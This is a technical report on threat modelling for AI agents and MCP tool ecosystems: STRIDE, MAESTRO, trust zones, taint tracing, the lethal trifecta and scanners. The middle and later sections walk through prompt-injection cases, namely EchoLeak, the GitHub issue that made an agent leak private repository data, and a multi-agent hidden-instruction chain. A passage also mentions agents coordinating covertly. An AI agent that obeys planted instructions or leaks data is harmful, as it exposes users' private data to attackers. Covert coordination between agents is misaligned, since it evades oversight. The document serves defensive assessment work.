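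Many MCP servers change between versions. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or addresses, and 40.6% had made what Kraishan calls a silent change, in which the identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination does not. That category includes every rewritten description, so many of these changes may be trivial. More seriously, 370 servers moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

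The registry is also little help in listing tools, since none of its 72,606 version records contains tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked the tools directly and found that 54.6% of those in the initial versions had been modified or withdrawn by the latest versions.

Deliberate tampering seems much rarer than ordinary change. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for tool descriptions containing hidden instructions to the model and found none, but a scan for known patterns would miss disguised instructions. A legitimate update can also invalidate an inventory just as easily as a malicious one.

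### When to update the inventory

Some changes leave a trace that software can check for automatically. Kraishan advises recording each server's host address and a digital fingerprint of its package at first use, then alerting the user if either changes. A new host should require fresh consent. Agent Audit has a rule that compares the current MCP configuration with a saved baseline. Other changes are visible only to someone who looks for them:

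| Change | Entries to update | How the owner could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A tool appears, disappears or has a new definition | The tool and anything it can feed | Compare the server's current list with a saved copy |
| A server moves to another host | All of its tools, and who controls them | Compare with the recorded address |
| A package or library changes | What the tool does and can change | Compare fingerprints, then check the code against the description |
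| An account gains permissions, or a server stores a new login | Identity and permissions | Review the accounts in the deployed system |
| The agent gains a memory store, document source, skill or partner agent | The new item and everything that can write to it | Compare configurations |

Replacing the model changes one entry and leaves the agent's reach the same, although earlier test results may no longer hold.

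*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed an MCP registry for 89 days, found that checking only the servers that have changed before misses too many outdated descriptions. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text of the description and periodically rechecking all servers.

Changes inside a remote server are the hardest to notice because the owner cannot fingerprint code that runs on someone else's computer. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical test calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools began behaving differently, though every server's recorded version number stayed the same. Answers can also change when the code has not, as they should for a tool that reports current conditions. But for a remote tool that should give stable answers, repeating a few harmless calls may be the only way to learn that its entry is out of date.

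## Drawing data flows and trust boundaries

Assessors draw a data flow diagram to show how information moves between an agent's parts, which an inventory only lists. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the diagram's four basic elements. External entities are people or systems outside the one under assessment, such as a customer. Processes handle data, data stores keep it, and data flows are the arrows connecting the other elements.

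To diagram the support agent, the assessor would put the customer at one edge, add the tools and stores from the inventory, and draw an arrow for each transfer, labelled with what it carries. A dashed line marks each trust boundary, and the arrows that cross one deserve the most attention. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to model the system as it really operates, because design documents simplify it.

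### What an agent adds to the diagram

A conventional diagram might show the support agent as a single process connected to the ticket system, the customer database and the mailbox. This would hide the model's context, the growing prompt in which the stranger's ticket and the private customer record mix. Microsoft therefore treats prompt assembly as its own security boundary.

Microsoft's guidance for Agent Framework, its software for building agents, assigns a trust level to each message in the context. Only system messages, which hold the developer's instructions, are trusted. User messages, tool results, the model's earlier output and the arguments it chooses for tools are all untrusted. These labels help an assessor record where text came from, but they don't stop the model from following instructions in it.

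If the support agent also keeps notes and can pass refunds to a second agent, its diagram needs at least these arrows:

| Data | From | To | Reason to mark a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket text | Ticket reader | Model's context | A stranger wrote it |
| Order number | Model's context | Record lookup | The ticket may have influenced the model's choice |
| Customer record | Record lookup | Model's context | Private data joins untrusted text |
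| Reply | Model's context | Customer's inbox | Data leaves the company |
| New note | Model's context | Long-term memory | Untrusted text may outlast the session |
| Old note | Long-term memory | Model's context | It may come from another customer's ticket |
| Refund request | Model's context | Refund agent | The second agent may treat it as an approved instruction |

Some arrows form loops, like the agent loop. *Reference data flows and threat models for security evaluations*, a Microsoft guide, treats each step as a potential security boundary.

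The diagram needs separate arrows for writing to memory and reading from it, because the two may happen weeks apart and involve different customers. Microsoft warns that restoring a saved session from an untrusted source amounts to accepting untrusted input, since someone who can edit the saved file could relabel a user's message as a system message.

The refund agent has its own context, so the assessor should draw it separately. Security architect Christian Schneider notes in *Every Component Passed Review* that agents often trust each other by default, and that two services with no direct connection may exchange instructions through a third.

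### Applying STRIDE to each part

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, developed at Microsoft. The assessor goes through the diagram and considers which kinds could affect each part:

| Threat | Meaning | Question about the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | Could someone file a ticket in another customer's name? |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Could an outsider edit the delivery note in a record? |
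| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove it | Do the logs show which run sent each reply? |
| Information disclosure | Exposing private data | Could a reply contain a stranger's address? |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Could a flood of long tickets exhaust the model budget? |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | Could a ticket's author look up any record? |

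The usual chart of which threats apply to which elements assigns all six threats to processes, spoofing and repudiation to external entities, and tampering, information disclosure and denial of service to stores and flows. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied a company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 stores, 27 flows and 2 external entities, so applying the chart would produce (10 × 6) + (34 × 3) + (2 × 2) = 166 questions, none of them about a sequence of steps.

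Analysts can also apply STRIDE to each interaction, as one group did in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022). They consider each transfer together with the parts at either end, which adds some context but still covers only one link of a longer chain.

*STRIDE-AI* (2026) adapts the six STRIDE threat categories to AI. Tampering includes contaminating a model's training data, and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its restrictions. The assessor lists threats at each trust boundary and then builds attack trees, which show how an attacker could combine several steps.

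### When every part passes review

In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) imagines a reviewer applying STRIDE to an enterprise assistant that reads email, retrieves documents and calls tools. The email component passes because mailbox access requires authentication and standard checks partly confirm who sent each message. Retrieval passes because it filters what it fetches and nothing directly trusts the results. The model passes because access controls protect it and its standing instructions. The tool connectors pass because they check permissions and allow only approved tools.

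An attack can still get through, and Schneider's real-world example is EchoLeak. Researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated this flaw in Microsoft Copilot in 2025, and Microsoft has since fixed it. The attacker hid instructions in an email that the recipient did not have to open. When the recipient later asked for a summary of recent emails, Copilot loaded the message into the same context as private mail and followed the instructions. Its answer made the recipient's browser send private data to the attacker.

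Like Snyk, Schneider argues that a part-by-part review is poor at catching harmful combinations of legitimate functions. He adds that STRIDE has no category for hostile text that stays in the system and influences a later decision, and that it treats the incoming email, the changed plan and the leak as separate threats, although the attacker needs all three in sequence.

The example is persuasive, but Schneider both described the system and wrote the review, so it can't show how often real reviewers make this mistake. He also seems generous in letting retrieval pass. A reviewer would struggle to conclude that nothing trusted the email if the diagram had an arrow from the retrieved email to the model's context, so part of the problem is an incomplete diagram. Schneider argues that STRIDE would expose the attack if the reviewer applied it to the whole path, and he still recommends it for individual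 components.

### Walking scenarios across five zones

To find such paths, Schneider divides an agent system into five zones, each with its own level of trust. Every transfer between zones is a trust boundary:

| Zone | What it covers | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input surfaces | User requests, emails, documents, outside data, tool descriptions | Not at all |
| 2. Planning and reasoning | Interpreting the goal and choosing tools | Not at all for instructions found in the context |
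| 3. Tool execution | Database queries, file operations, other calls | Only as far as the current task requires |
| 4. Memory and state | The conversation, intermediate results, long-term notes | Uncertain, because past sessions or other users may have written it |
| 5. Inter-agent communication | Messages between agents | No more than the sender's least trustworthy input |

One component can involve several zones. For example, a document search is a tool call in zone 3, but the documents it returns are inputs in zone 1.

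The assessor maps the system to these zones, lists every channel through which an attacker could introduce content, and invents a concrete scenario for each. They then follow each scenario from zone to zone, asking at every step what could go wrong, which controls would prevent it, and what would happen if those controls failed.

Schneider describes a customer service system with four agents. A triage agent routes requests, a knowledge agent finds information, a transaction agent changes accounts, and a supervisor coordinates the others. A customer's request contains hidden instructions (zone 1), which alter the triage agent's plan (zone 2). The triage agent forwards the instructions to the knowledge agent (zone 5), which adds genuine information and passes everything to the transaction agent. The transaction agent assumes the other agents have validated the request and changes the account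 (zone 3). The supervisor records the transaction as legitimate because every agent followed the protocol. If the instructions also reach the supervisor's memory (zone 4), they could affect later customers.

No single agent did anything unusual here, so monitoring each one separately would probably miss the attack. Schneider recommends that every agent check incoming messages, that the triage agent be unable to instruct the transaction agent directly, and that a person approve sensitive changes after seeing the full chain of reasoning.

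The assessor turns the most serious scenarios into attack trees, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps needed to reach it below. Steps joined by "and" must all succeed, whereas any one of the steps joined by "or" is enough. In this example, the triage agent has to process the hostile text and forward it, and the transaction agent has to act on it, so a control that reliably prevents any one of those steps blocks the path. But the text could arrive in the customer's message, an attached file or stored preferences, so a filter on messages alone would leave the other two routes open.

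Next, the assessor matches each step in the tree to OWASP's list of agentic risks and looks up the corresponding requirements in AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. OWASP cautions that its mapping between the two "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", so the assessor still has to confirm that a control blocks the step. Finally, the assessor considers how each control could fail, checks every type of session for the lethal trifecta, and looks for parts of the system that the scenarios missed.

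Schneider's talk condenses this into a checklist for each crossing between zones, with the rule that any answer other than "yes" reveals a gap. The rule fails for at least one question, whether unvalidated tool output can write to persistent memory, because "yes" is the dangerous answer there. A team should decide the safe answer to each question before using the checklist.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

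MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome, divides a system by technology. Ken Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced it through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Its layers could apply to the support agent as follows:

| Layer | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model |
| 2. Data operations | Customer records and notes on earlier tickets |
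| 3. Agent frameworks | The harness |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers that run the harness |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and monitoring |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access controls, which affect every other layer |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Customers and the refund agent |

The assessor sorts components into layers, checks each layer against a list of threats, and then looks for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure at layer 4 and uses that access to corrupt the agent's data store at layer 2. The corrupted data then affects the next update of the model at layer 1. The assessor then ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, plans controls, and keeps monitoring the system after the controls are in place.

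MAESTRO's layers help assessors find omissions. An assessor following a customer's ticket might never consider whether an attacker could alter the logs, but MAESTRO lists monitoring from the start. The framework is less suited to finding action chains. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, part of a public playbook for the framework, assigns MCP servers and tool definitions to layer 3, so a chain from one server's tool to another's may stay within that layer.

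The boundaries between layers are also unclear. Huang lists tool misuse under layer 7, the playbook puts it in layer 3, and *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes tool interaction as layer 4. Two competent assessors could therefore find the same chain but map it to different layers, which would make it misleading to compare systems by the number of threats in each layer.

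### OWASP's guide for several agents

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the foundation's existing list of agentic threats to systems in which several agents coordinate. The playbook combines this guide with MAESTRO. At each layer, the assessor considers the agents' variable outputs, their autonomy, how they establish identity, and how they communicate with each other.

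The guide's three worked examples, which the playbook summarises in *Case Studies*, cover an agent that handles expense claims, a platform called ElizaOS whose agents make blockchain transactions, and MCP itself. In the expense example, the model invents a rule, document retrieval finds text that seems to support it, and the agent approves a claim on that basis. This chain crosses three layers without an attacker. An ElizaOS agent can also get stuck in a loop of costly transactions without being attacked.

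*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) identifies gaps in the guide's coverage of how agents can fail together, including unsafe escalation through delegation, covert coordination between agents, and breakdowns in reasoning between an agent that plans and one that carries out the plan. In the support system, an assessor could look for unsafe escalation by checking whether the refund agent can do things for the support agent that the support agent is not allowed to do itself.

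### How much work each method takes

STRIDE's workload grows with the size of the diagram. The five-zone method needs at least one scenario for each entry point, plus attack trees for the worst ones. The support agent's entry points would include tickets, editable parts of customer records, memory and tool descriptions, so a small team could probably work through the scenarios in a workshop.

The MAESTRO playbook requires much more work. It has ten phases, and the assessor checks seven controls, including authentication, input validation and logging, wherever data crosses between trust zones. The assessor also records ten items of information about each threat, from the affected components to the complexity of the attack. This work may be worthwhile for a bank's payment agents, but it seems excessive for an agent that searches public web pages.

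Software can do some of this. Leath and Huang describe TITO, a code scanner that uses MAESTRO's layers. On a sample agent with five tool capabilities, it found 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats in about three seconds. It also traced a path from a user's message through the model to shell commands, database queries and outgoing notifications, with no permission check along the way. TITO can scan each proposed code change and report only the threats it introduces, which helps keep the threat model current.

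TITO analyzes code, so it concentrates on layers 1 to 3 and leaves most of the deployed system to the assessor. It also creates more work. For one moderately complex agent, it recommended 204 fixes.

### Whether the newer methods find more threats

There is little evidence that the newer methods find more threats than STRIDE. Schneider relies on worked scenarios and his experience reviewing systems, and Huang's article gives only illustrative examples. The playbook describes the OWASP guide's examples as plausible scenarios, not real incidents. Leath and Huang show that TITO can produce a credible chain, but they do not compare it with human reviewers or report its false alarms. Leath also publishes the tool, and Huang created the framework.

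The closest independent test is by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, who applied three other AI-specific methods to the market-report system. They compared the results with an earlier edition of OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant. One method identified threats in three of these categories: data disclosure, poisoning and excessive resource use. The other two methods identified threats in the same three categories and also found prompt injection.

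None of the methods found excessive agency or improper output handling, in which other software uses a model's output without adequate checks. Both matter for action chains because they concern what happens after the model has read hostile content. Even methods designed for AI may therefore focus on the model's inputs and miss what its output can do.

The study covered a single system, and the researchers examined only its AI-related parts. They also had to judge which OWASP category each threat belonged to. Seven members of the development team preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software, but they based their ratings on a report and had not used the methods.

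Older research on ordinary software suggests that the number of threats found is a poor measure of a good analysis. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared a team using STRIDE with one using eSTRIDE, a variant intended to narrow the analysis. The STRIDE team recorded 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13, but the eSTRIDE team found eight high-priority threats and the STRIDE team found four. Fifteen of the STRIDE team's entries lacked enough information to assess. Only one team used each method, so the difference could easily be due to the people involved.

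The evidence for attack trees is similarly weak. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat* (2024) cites an experiment in which participants found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases (descriptions of how someone might abuse a system), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The argument for adding scenarios to STRIDE is therefore mainly logical. A review that considers each part separately has nowhere to record a harmful sequence. It makes sense to draw the context and memory explicitly, use STRIDE on the parts, trace scenarios from untrusted inputs to sensitive tools, and use MAESTRO's layers to check for omissions. The scenarios still depend on the assessor's imagination. An assessor who doesn't realise that a courier can edit the delivery note in a customer record won't trace that note into the model's context.

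## Tracing untrusted data to sensitive actions

A data flow diagram shows where hostile text could enter an agent and which tools could do harm, but the assessor still has to work out which entry points can influence which tools. Some published methods follow the data along each path, while others only check whether an agent has a dangerous combination of abilities.

### Taint tracing

In NVIDIA's form of taint tracing, once untrusted data enters a run, every later model and its output count as untrusted, and so does every later tool, along with its actions and results. This applies whether or not the data influenced the model. A run marked this way can use sensitive tools only with fresh approval, if at all. The rule is crude but reasonable, because a model's output doesn't reliably show what influenced it.

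At levels 1 and 2 of NVIDIA's autonomy scale, the workflow has no loops, so the mark can only move forward along paths the assessor has already listed. All nine paths of the level 2 support system begin with a customer's ticket, so they all carry the mark. Only the three that end in a reply send an email, and the assessor can concentrate on those.

A level 3 agent can call any of its tools again after reading untrusted data. NVIDIA calls taint tracing "almost intractable" in the general case at this level, because the agent's loop can carry the data to any other component. If an agent makes 20 calls and the second reads a web page, the remaining 18 are all marked as tainted, so the marks do little to help the assessor decide which calls to examine.

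Taint tracing is more useful for a level 3 agent that rarely reads outside content. If a coding agent works on a company's own trusted files and opens a public web page in only one run in ten, the other nine runs need no extra approval. If the owner of a level 3 system can neither clean untrusted data nor trace taint, NVIDIA recommends requiring manual approval for every potentially sensitive tool as a last resort.

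CSA's draft addendum included taint tracing as well as workflow mapping. Responses to the consultation suggest that companies may find taint tracing hard to put into practice. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG, 2026) welcomed the idea but asked for more guidance. The security company CrowdStrike (2025) argued that taint tracing depends on detailed and timely records of what each system is doing (telemetry). CrowdStrike sells products that collect such records, but its point is sound, because companies cannot mark a run as tainted if they cannot observe it.

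Blocking an agent's tools can also interfere with legitimate work. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested a rule that restricted an agent based on which files it had read. The rule stopped the leaks the researchers had observed, but also prevented the agent from encoding public files and making transfers the user had authorised.

### The GitHub case

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, a May 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, shows what these methods are meant to find. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent work with a user's repositories, the project folders where developers keep code. Repositories can be public or private, and by default anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. The company's researchers filed an issue on a public repository and included instructions for the agent in it. They then gave the agent an ordinary request to look at the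 repository's open issues.

| Step | What the agent did | Role in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the issues on the public repository | Source, because anyone can write an issue |
| 2 | Read files in the user's private repositories | Private data joins the untrusted text |
| 3 | Proposed a change to the public repository that included the private data | Sink, because anyone can read the proposal |

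The leaked details included the name of a private project, a plan to move abroad and a salary. The researchers used repositories they had created for the demonstration, so the result shows that the chain works but not how often attackers use it.

Invariant Labs emphasises that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. The agent used Claude 4 Opus, a very recent model at the time, and the model's safety training did not prevent the leak. The application asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many users choose to allow all calls and stop watching. The approvals that taint tracing relies on could fail in the same way.

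Invariant recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also proposes a rule that limits each session to one repository, which would have blocked step 2. The rule would block legitimate tasks that need two repositories. Since it checks only repository tools, it would not stop the agent from leaking a file by email.

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, applies a form of taint tracing to the same case. Its system, SAMOS, is a gateway that every tool call must pass through. A developer or administrator labels the confidentiality of what each tool reads and of where it writes as either "high" or "low". When the agent reads public issues, the gateway marks the session as low and then refuses an attempt to read a private repository, so the chain stops before any private data reaches the model's context.

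The GitHub case also shows why labelling whole tools is difficult. The same tool can read files from both public and private repositories, so neither a public nor a private label is always right. Ntousakis suggests having the tool report the confidentiality of each result, or splitting it into a public version and a private version. The first option requires changing the tool's code. The second makes the server more complex and depends on the agent choosing the right version. Ntousakis evaluates SAMOS only on this case, so it is unclear how much ordinary work the gateway would block.

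### The lethal trifecta

Three weeks after the GitHub demonstration, Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) named the combination that makes such a leak possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The GitHub server provides all three by itself.

Untrusted content includes any text or image that an attacker controls and that could reach the model. A mailbox qualifies because anyone can send an email to it. External communication includes any web request, even one that only loads an image, and any link that the user might click. An assessor who counted only email and messaging tools would miss some of the ways data can leave. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft Copilot, for example, the data left through the recipient's browser.

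Willison observes that vendors have usually fixed these flaws by closing the route that carried the data out. That can protect a vendor's own product, but it does not help a user who combines tools from several suppliers, as MCP encourages people to do. He is also sceptical of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security. He advises these users to avoid the combination entirely.

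### Toxic flow analysis

Checking for the trifecta by hand is easy when an agent has three tools, but harder when it has dozens. Invariant Labs (2025) introduced toxic flow analysis to automate this check.

Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) divides toxic flow analysis into two steps. The first is to build a graph of the sequences in which the agent might use its tools, and label each tool with how far to trust it, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. The second is to find and score the sequences that would cause a security violation. The analysis can use the agent's configuration, records of its behaviour in production, or both.

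Invariant Labs argues that an assessor has to consider every possible combination of tools, because the agent may use any of them together. Ten tools have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, including the empty one. The labels reduce the work by narrowing these to the combinations that matter. If three of the ten tools can return untrusted content, four can read private data and two can send data out, there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations that could leak data, which is manageable compared with the 100,000 five-call sequences in the earlier illustration. However, counting roles leaves out the arguments to each call, such as which repository the agent opens.

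Snyk scores flows on factors such as how sensitive the data is, how easy the flow is to exploit, how broad the access is, and where the data could go. A flow that could send production secrets to any outside address ranks above one that could send harmless metadata to a controlled internal system. Snyk does not give a formula, so an assessor cannot recalculate a score or tell how much each factor contributed.

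Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* sets out the conditions for two kinds of toxic flow. A data leak needs three kinds of tool, while a destructive flow needs two:

| Kind of tool | Needed for a data leak? | Needed for a destructive flow? | Support agent's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content: its output could be malicious | Yes | Yes | Ticket reader |
| Private data: it exposes private data to the agent | Yes | No | Record lookup |
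| Public sink: it can send information back to the attacker | Yes | No | Email |
| Destructive: it can do irreversible damage | No | Yes | None |

In a data leak, the agent uses the first tool for an unrelated task and receives the attacker's instructions in the result. It then fetches private data with the second tool and sends it out with the third. One tool can fill all three roles, so an agent with a single tool can still leak data. The support agent meets the conditions for a data leak because it can email any address. If the company added a refund tool, the agent would also meet the conditions for a destructive flow, since Invariant Labs counts sending money as destructive.

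This kind of warning identifies a reachable chain, meaning one that the map allows. It does not show that the model would follow the attacker's instructions.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) applies a similar approach to public MCP servers. Its analyser, MCP-SEC, sorts tools by whether they can bring in untrusted content, collect private data or disclose it. It then runs the tools to confirm that they can perform the risky operation. This step should remove some false alarms, because many tool descriptions list functions that the code does not provide.

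### The scanner

Invariant released toxic flow analysis as part of MCP-scan, a program Snyk has since renamed Agent Scan. According to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan*, the old package now installs the new one. The program searches a computer for agents' configuration files, connects to the MCP servers listed there and retrieves their tool descriptions. It runs some checks locally and sends the tools' names and descriptions to Snyk for further analysis.

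Connecting to a server on the same computer executes whatever commands the configuration contains. Snyk's program therefore asks for consent before starting each server in an interactive scan, and Snyk recommends scanning untrusted configurations in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), which presents a competing tool, describes Agent Scan as combining a language model's judgement with handwritten rules. This method cannot prove that an agent is free of malicious behaviour, and hostile text could mislead the language model.

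The program can also miss a flow that involves a tool it does not cover. Snyk Labs acknowledged this after studying an attack that reached Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, through the issue tracker Jira. MCP-scan would not have detected the attack because it covered only the servers a user had installed, and the attack relied on tools built into Cursor. Snyk then added Cursor's built-in tools to the scanner, but the same problem could arise with another product's built-in tools.

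Reviewers should also find out which tools the owner exempted from the scan, because an exempted tool shows as green even if the program detects a problem. They should record the program's version too. According to the documentation reproduced in TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*, the output is experimental and subject to change, so two versions may report the same flow differently.

### The Rule of Two

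Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C is wider than Willison's third condition because it also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a booking. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties in the same session should not operate autonomously. A person should approve its actions, or the owner should have another reliable way to validate them.

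Meta gives three hypothetical agents, each of which restricts a different property:

| Agent | Property restricted | How |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent for internal systems | A | Filter everything the agent reads by who wrote it |
| Web research assistant | B | Run the browser in a sandbox without the user's saved sessions |
| Travel assistant | C | Ask the user to confirm bookings and payments, and limit which web addresses the agent can visit |

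The support agent needs property A because its job is to read tickets from strangers. The company could remove B by limiting the agent to general questions, or restrict C by having an employee approve each reply. In the GitHub case, the user could remove B by giving the agent access only to public repositories.

An agent may also change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet first, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because the untrusted text is still in the model's context. If the agent regained the ability to communicate, an attacker could complete the chain.

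Starting a new session clears the agent's context but may not clear its memory. If the agent saved a note from a hostile web page, the new session can have property A from the start. An assessor who applies the rule to each session separately should treat memory as a possible source of untrusted input.

### What the quick checks miss

The trifecta and the data-leak category cover only data theft, so an assessor who relies on them can miss attacks that cause other harm. Suppose a refund agent reads customers' messages and can make payments, but has no access to private records. A hostile message could still cause it to pay out money. Invariant's destructive category covers this case. The Rule of Two covers it only if the assessor counts the payment system as a sensitive system under property B. That reading would be sensible, but an assessor who thinks of B as private data would not flag the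 agent.

Other cases are harder to classify, such as an agent that reads customers' fault reports and posts service updates on a public website. It has properties A and C, but it could pass all of these checks because it may have no private data and the company can delete its posts. A few false reports could still make it announce an outage that never happened.

The checks also miss mistakes that happen without an attacker. An agent that reads only trusted internal records and emails payslips has properties B and C, so it satisfies the Rule of Two even though it could send a payslip to the wrong employee. Meta acknowledges that the rule is not enough to protect against agents' mistakes, excessive privileges, or less serious results of prompt injection such as misinformation. It also warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

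These checks also flag many agents that are doing what their owners want. Nearly any assistant that reads a person's email and sends replies has the full trifecta. Flagging them all is correct, but it does not help a company with twenty email assistants decide which to examine first. The checks are probably most useful for deciding which agents need a full map of their data flows, and for spotting when a new tool completes a dangerous combination.

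### False alarms and misses

No independent researchers appear to have measured how often Agent Scan's toxic-flow warnings are right or how many toxic flows it misses. Invariant and Snyk have published demonstrations but no error rates. Under its terms, Snyk treats large-scale scanning through its standard service as abuse and blocks the accounts responsible, so researchers would need its cooperation to test thousands of agents.

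Recommendations from other companies do not fill this gap. In November 2025, Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI*, an entry in the technology consultancy's regular guide to new techniques, described the method as "still in its early stages". By April 2026, Thoughtworks was calling it a primary technique and encouraging teams to use tools such as Agent Scan, but it still rated the method "Assess" and gave no error rates.

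MCP-scan did poorly in an independent test, but on a different task, detecting malicious servers. For *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), researchers generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. MCP-scan detected four, all with hostile instructions in their tool descriptions. The result is of little use for judging the accuracy of toxic flow analysis, which looks for dangerous combinations of non-malicious tools, and the program has changed since then. It does show that a clean scan is weak evidence that a server is safe.

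A tool's description may reveal little about whether the tool is safe. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of Cisco's MCP scanner on tool lists from 1,907 sessions, some involving tampered servers. Working offline with pattern-matching rules, the scanner flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the others, which is no better than chance. Agent Scan also works from descriptions but analyses them differently, so its error rates may differ.

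Some flaws are visible only in the code. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) compares its analyser, which traces data through a server's code, with two scanners, Cisco's and MCPSafetyScanner. The analyser missed 7.7% of the vulnerable servers and raised no false alarms on the benign ones, while the scanners each missed at least 63.8%. Many of the flaws the scanners missed involved data passing from a tool's arguments to a dangerous operation inside the tool.

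None of these studies measures chains of several tools. The closest evidence comes from *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents an analyser called SCAN-MCP. It uses a language model to suggest which tools on a server could affect one another, then applies fixed checks to the results. In a sample of 100 servers, it reported 20 harmful chains, and the researchers reproduced 19 of them in a sandbox. When they tried the last tool in each of those 19 chains by itself, it never caused the harm, which suggests that the earlier steps were necessary.

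A precision of 19 out of 20 is high, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 99%, and the uncertainty is probably greater than that because the 19 chains came from only nine servers.

SCAN-MCP's evidence filters reduce false alarms but also remove some real chains. When Zha and colleagues ran it without the filters, it reported 96 chains, of which they confirmed 27. The filters had excluded 68 unconfirmed chains and 8 of the 27 confirmed ones (about 30%). The full miss rate is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the harmful chains on those servers. For an agent that can make payments, an owner might reasonably prefer the unfiltered list and pay someone to check it.

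Zha and colleagues left Agent Scan out of their comparison because it examines an installed agent's configuration, whereas SCAN-MCP examines a server's code. SCAN-MCP looks for chains only within a single server. It could find a chain like the one in the GitHub case, but it would miss the support agent's chain if the ticket reader, record lookup and email tool were on separate servers.

Even a correct path does not prove that data moved along it. Cai and colleagues tested FIDES, a system that controls information flow while an agent runs, on a benchmark called TaintBench. FIDES raised 106 false alarms, mostly because it treats a path from source to sink as strong evidence that the data travelled along it. It also missed 92 cases, including some where the agent had reworded the data or used it in a later session.

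Kraishan found a similar weakness in the code scanner behind the MCP registry study. Between 79% and 93% of the scanner's warnings were correct for problems it could recognise from a narrow text pattern, but only 17% to 24% were correct for problems that depended on what later happened to a value, such as whether some text reached a command line. One person judged all the warnings, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. An assessor should therefore check a reported path by hand before treating it as a finding.

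## Mapping which tools can feed one another

Toxic flow analysis can show that an agent has a dangerous combination of tools, but not whether anything would pass from one tool to the next. A tool graph records those connections, with a node for each tool and an arrow, or edge, from each tool to any other that can use its output. Agent Audit and AgentSecGraph can help find the nodes. The edges are harder to find because they do not appear in any tool's code. For example, the support agent's record lookup never calls the email tool, but the model calls both and passes the customer's details from one to the other. As Zha and colleagues point out, a conventional code analyser would find no connection between two such tools, even with the full source code of both.

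### How AgentRaft builds its graph

*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents an analyser that builds a tool graph and uses it to test whether an agent sends out more data than it should. The analyser looks for leaks that happen in normal use, without an attacker.

The nodes are individual functions, since one tool may offer several. An edge from function A to function B means that A's output can supply B's input. AgentRaft starts with every ordered pair of functions and removes pairs in two steps.

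It first compares data types, which takes little compute because it needs no language model. It keeps a pair of tools, A and B, if A's output has the same type as B's input, if one type contains the other (such as a piece of text and a list of texts), or if one type can be converted to the other. It then uses a language model to assess, from the function descriptions and parameter names, whether A's output would make sense as B's input.

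Suppose the support agent's ticket and order numbers are text, and its email tool returns only "true" or "false" to confirm that a message went out. The three tools make 3 × 2 = 6 ordered pairs:

| From | To | Do the types fit? | Does the connection make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | Look up record | Yes | Yes, the message contains an order number |
| Read ticket | Send reply | Yes | Yes, the reply answers the message |
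| Look up record | Send reply | Yes | Yes, the record contains the delivery date |
| Look up record | Read ticket | Yes | No, the record contains no ticket number |
| Send reply | Read ticket | No | Not considered |
| Send reply | Look up record | No | Not considered |

Three edges remain. If the company later adds past ticket numbers to its customer records, the fourth pair becomes an edge too.

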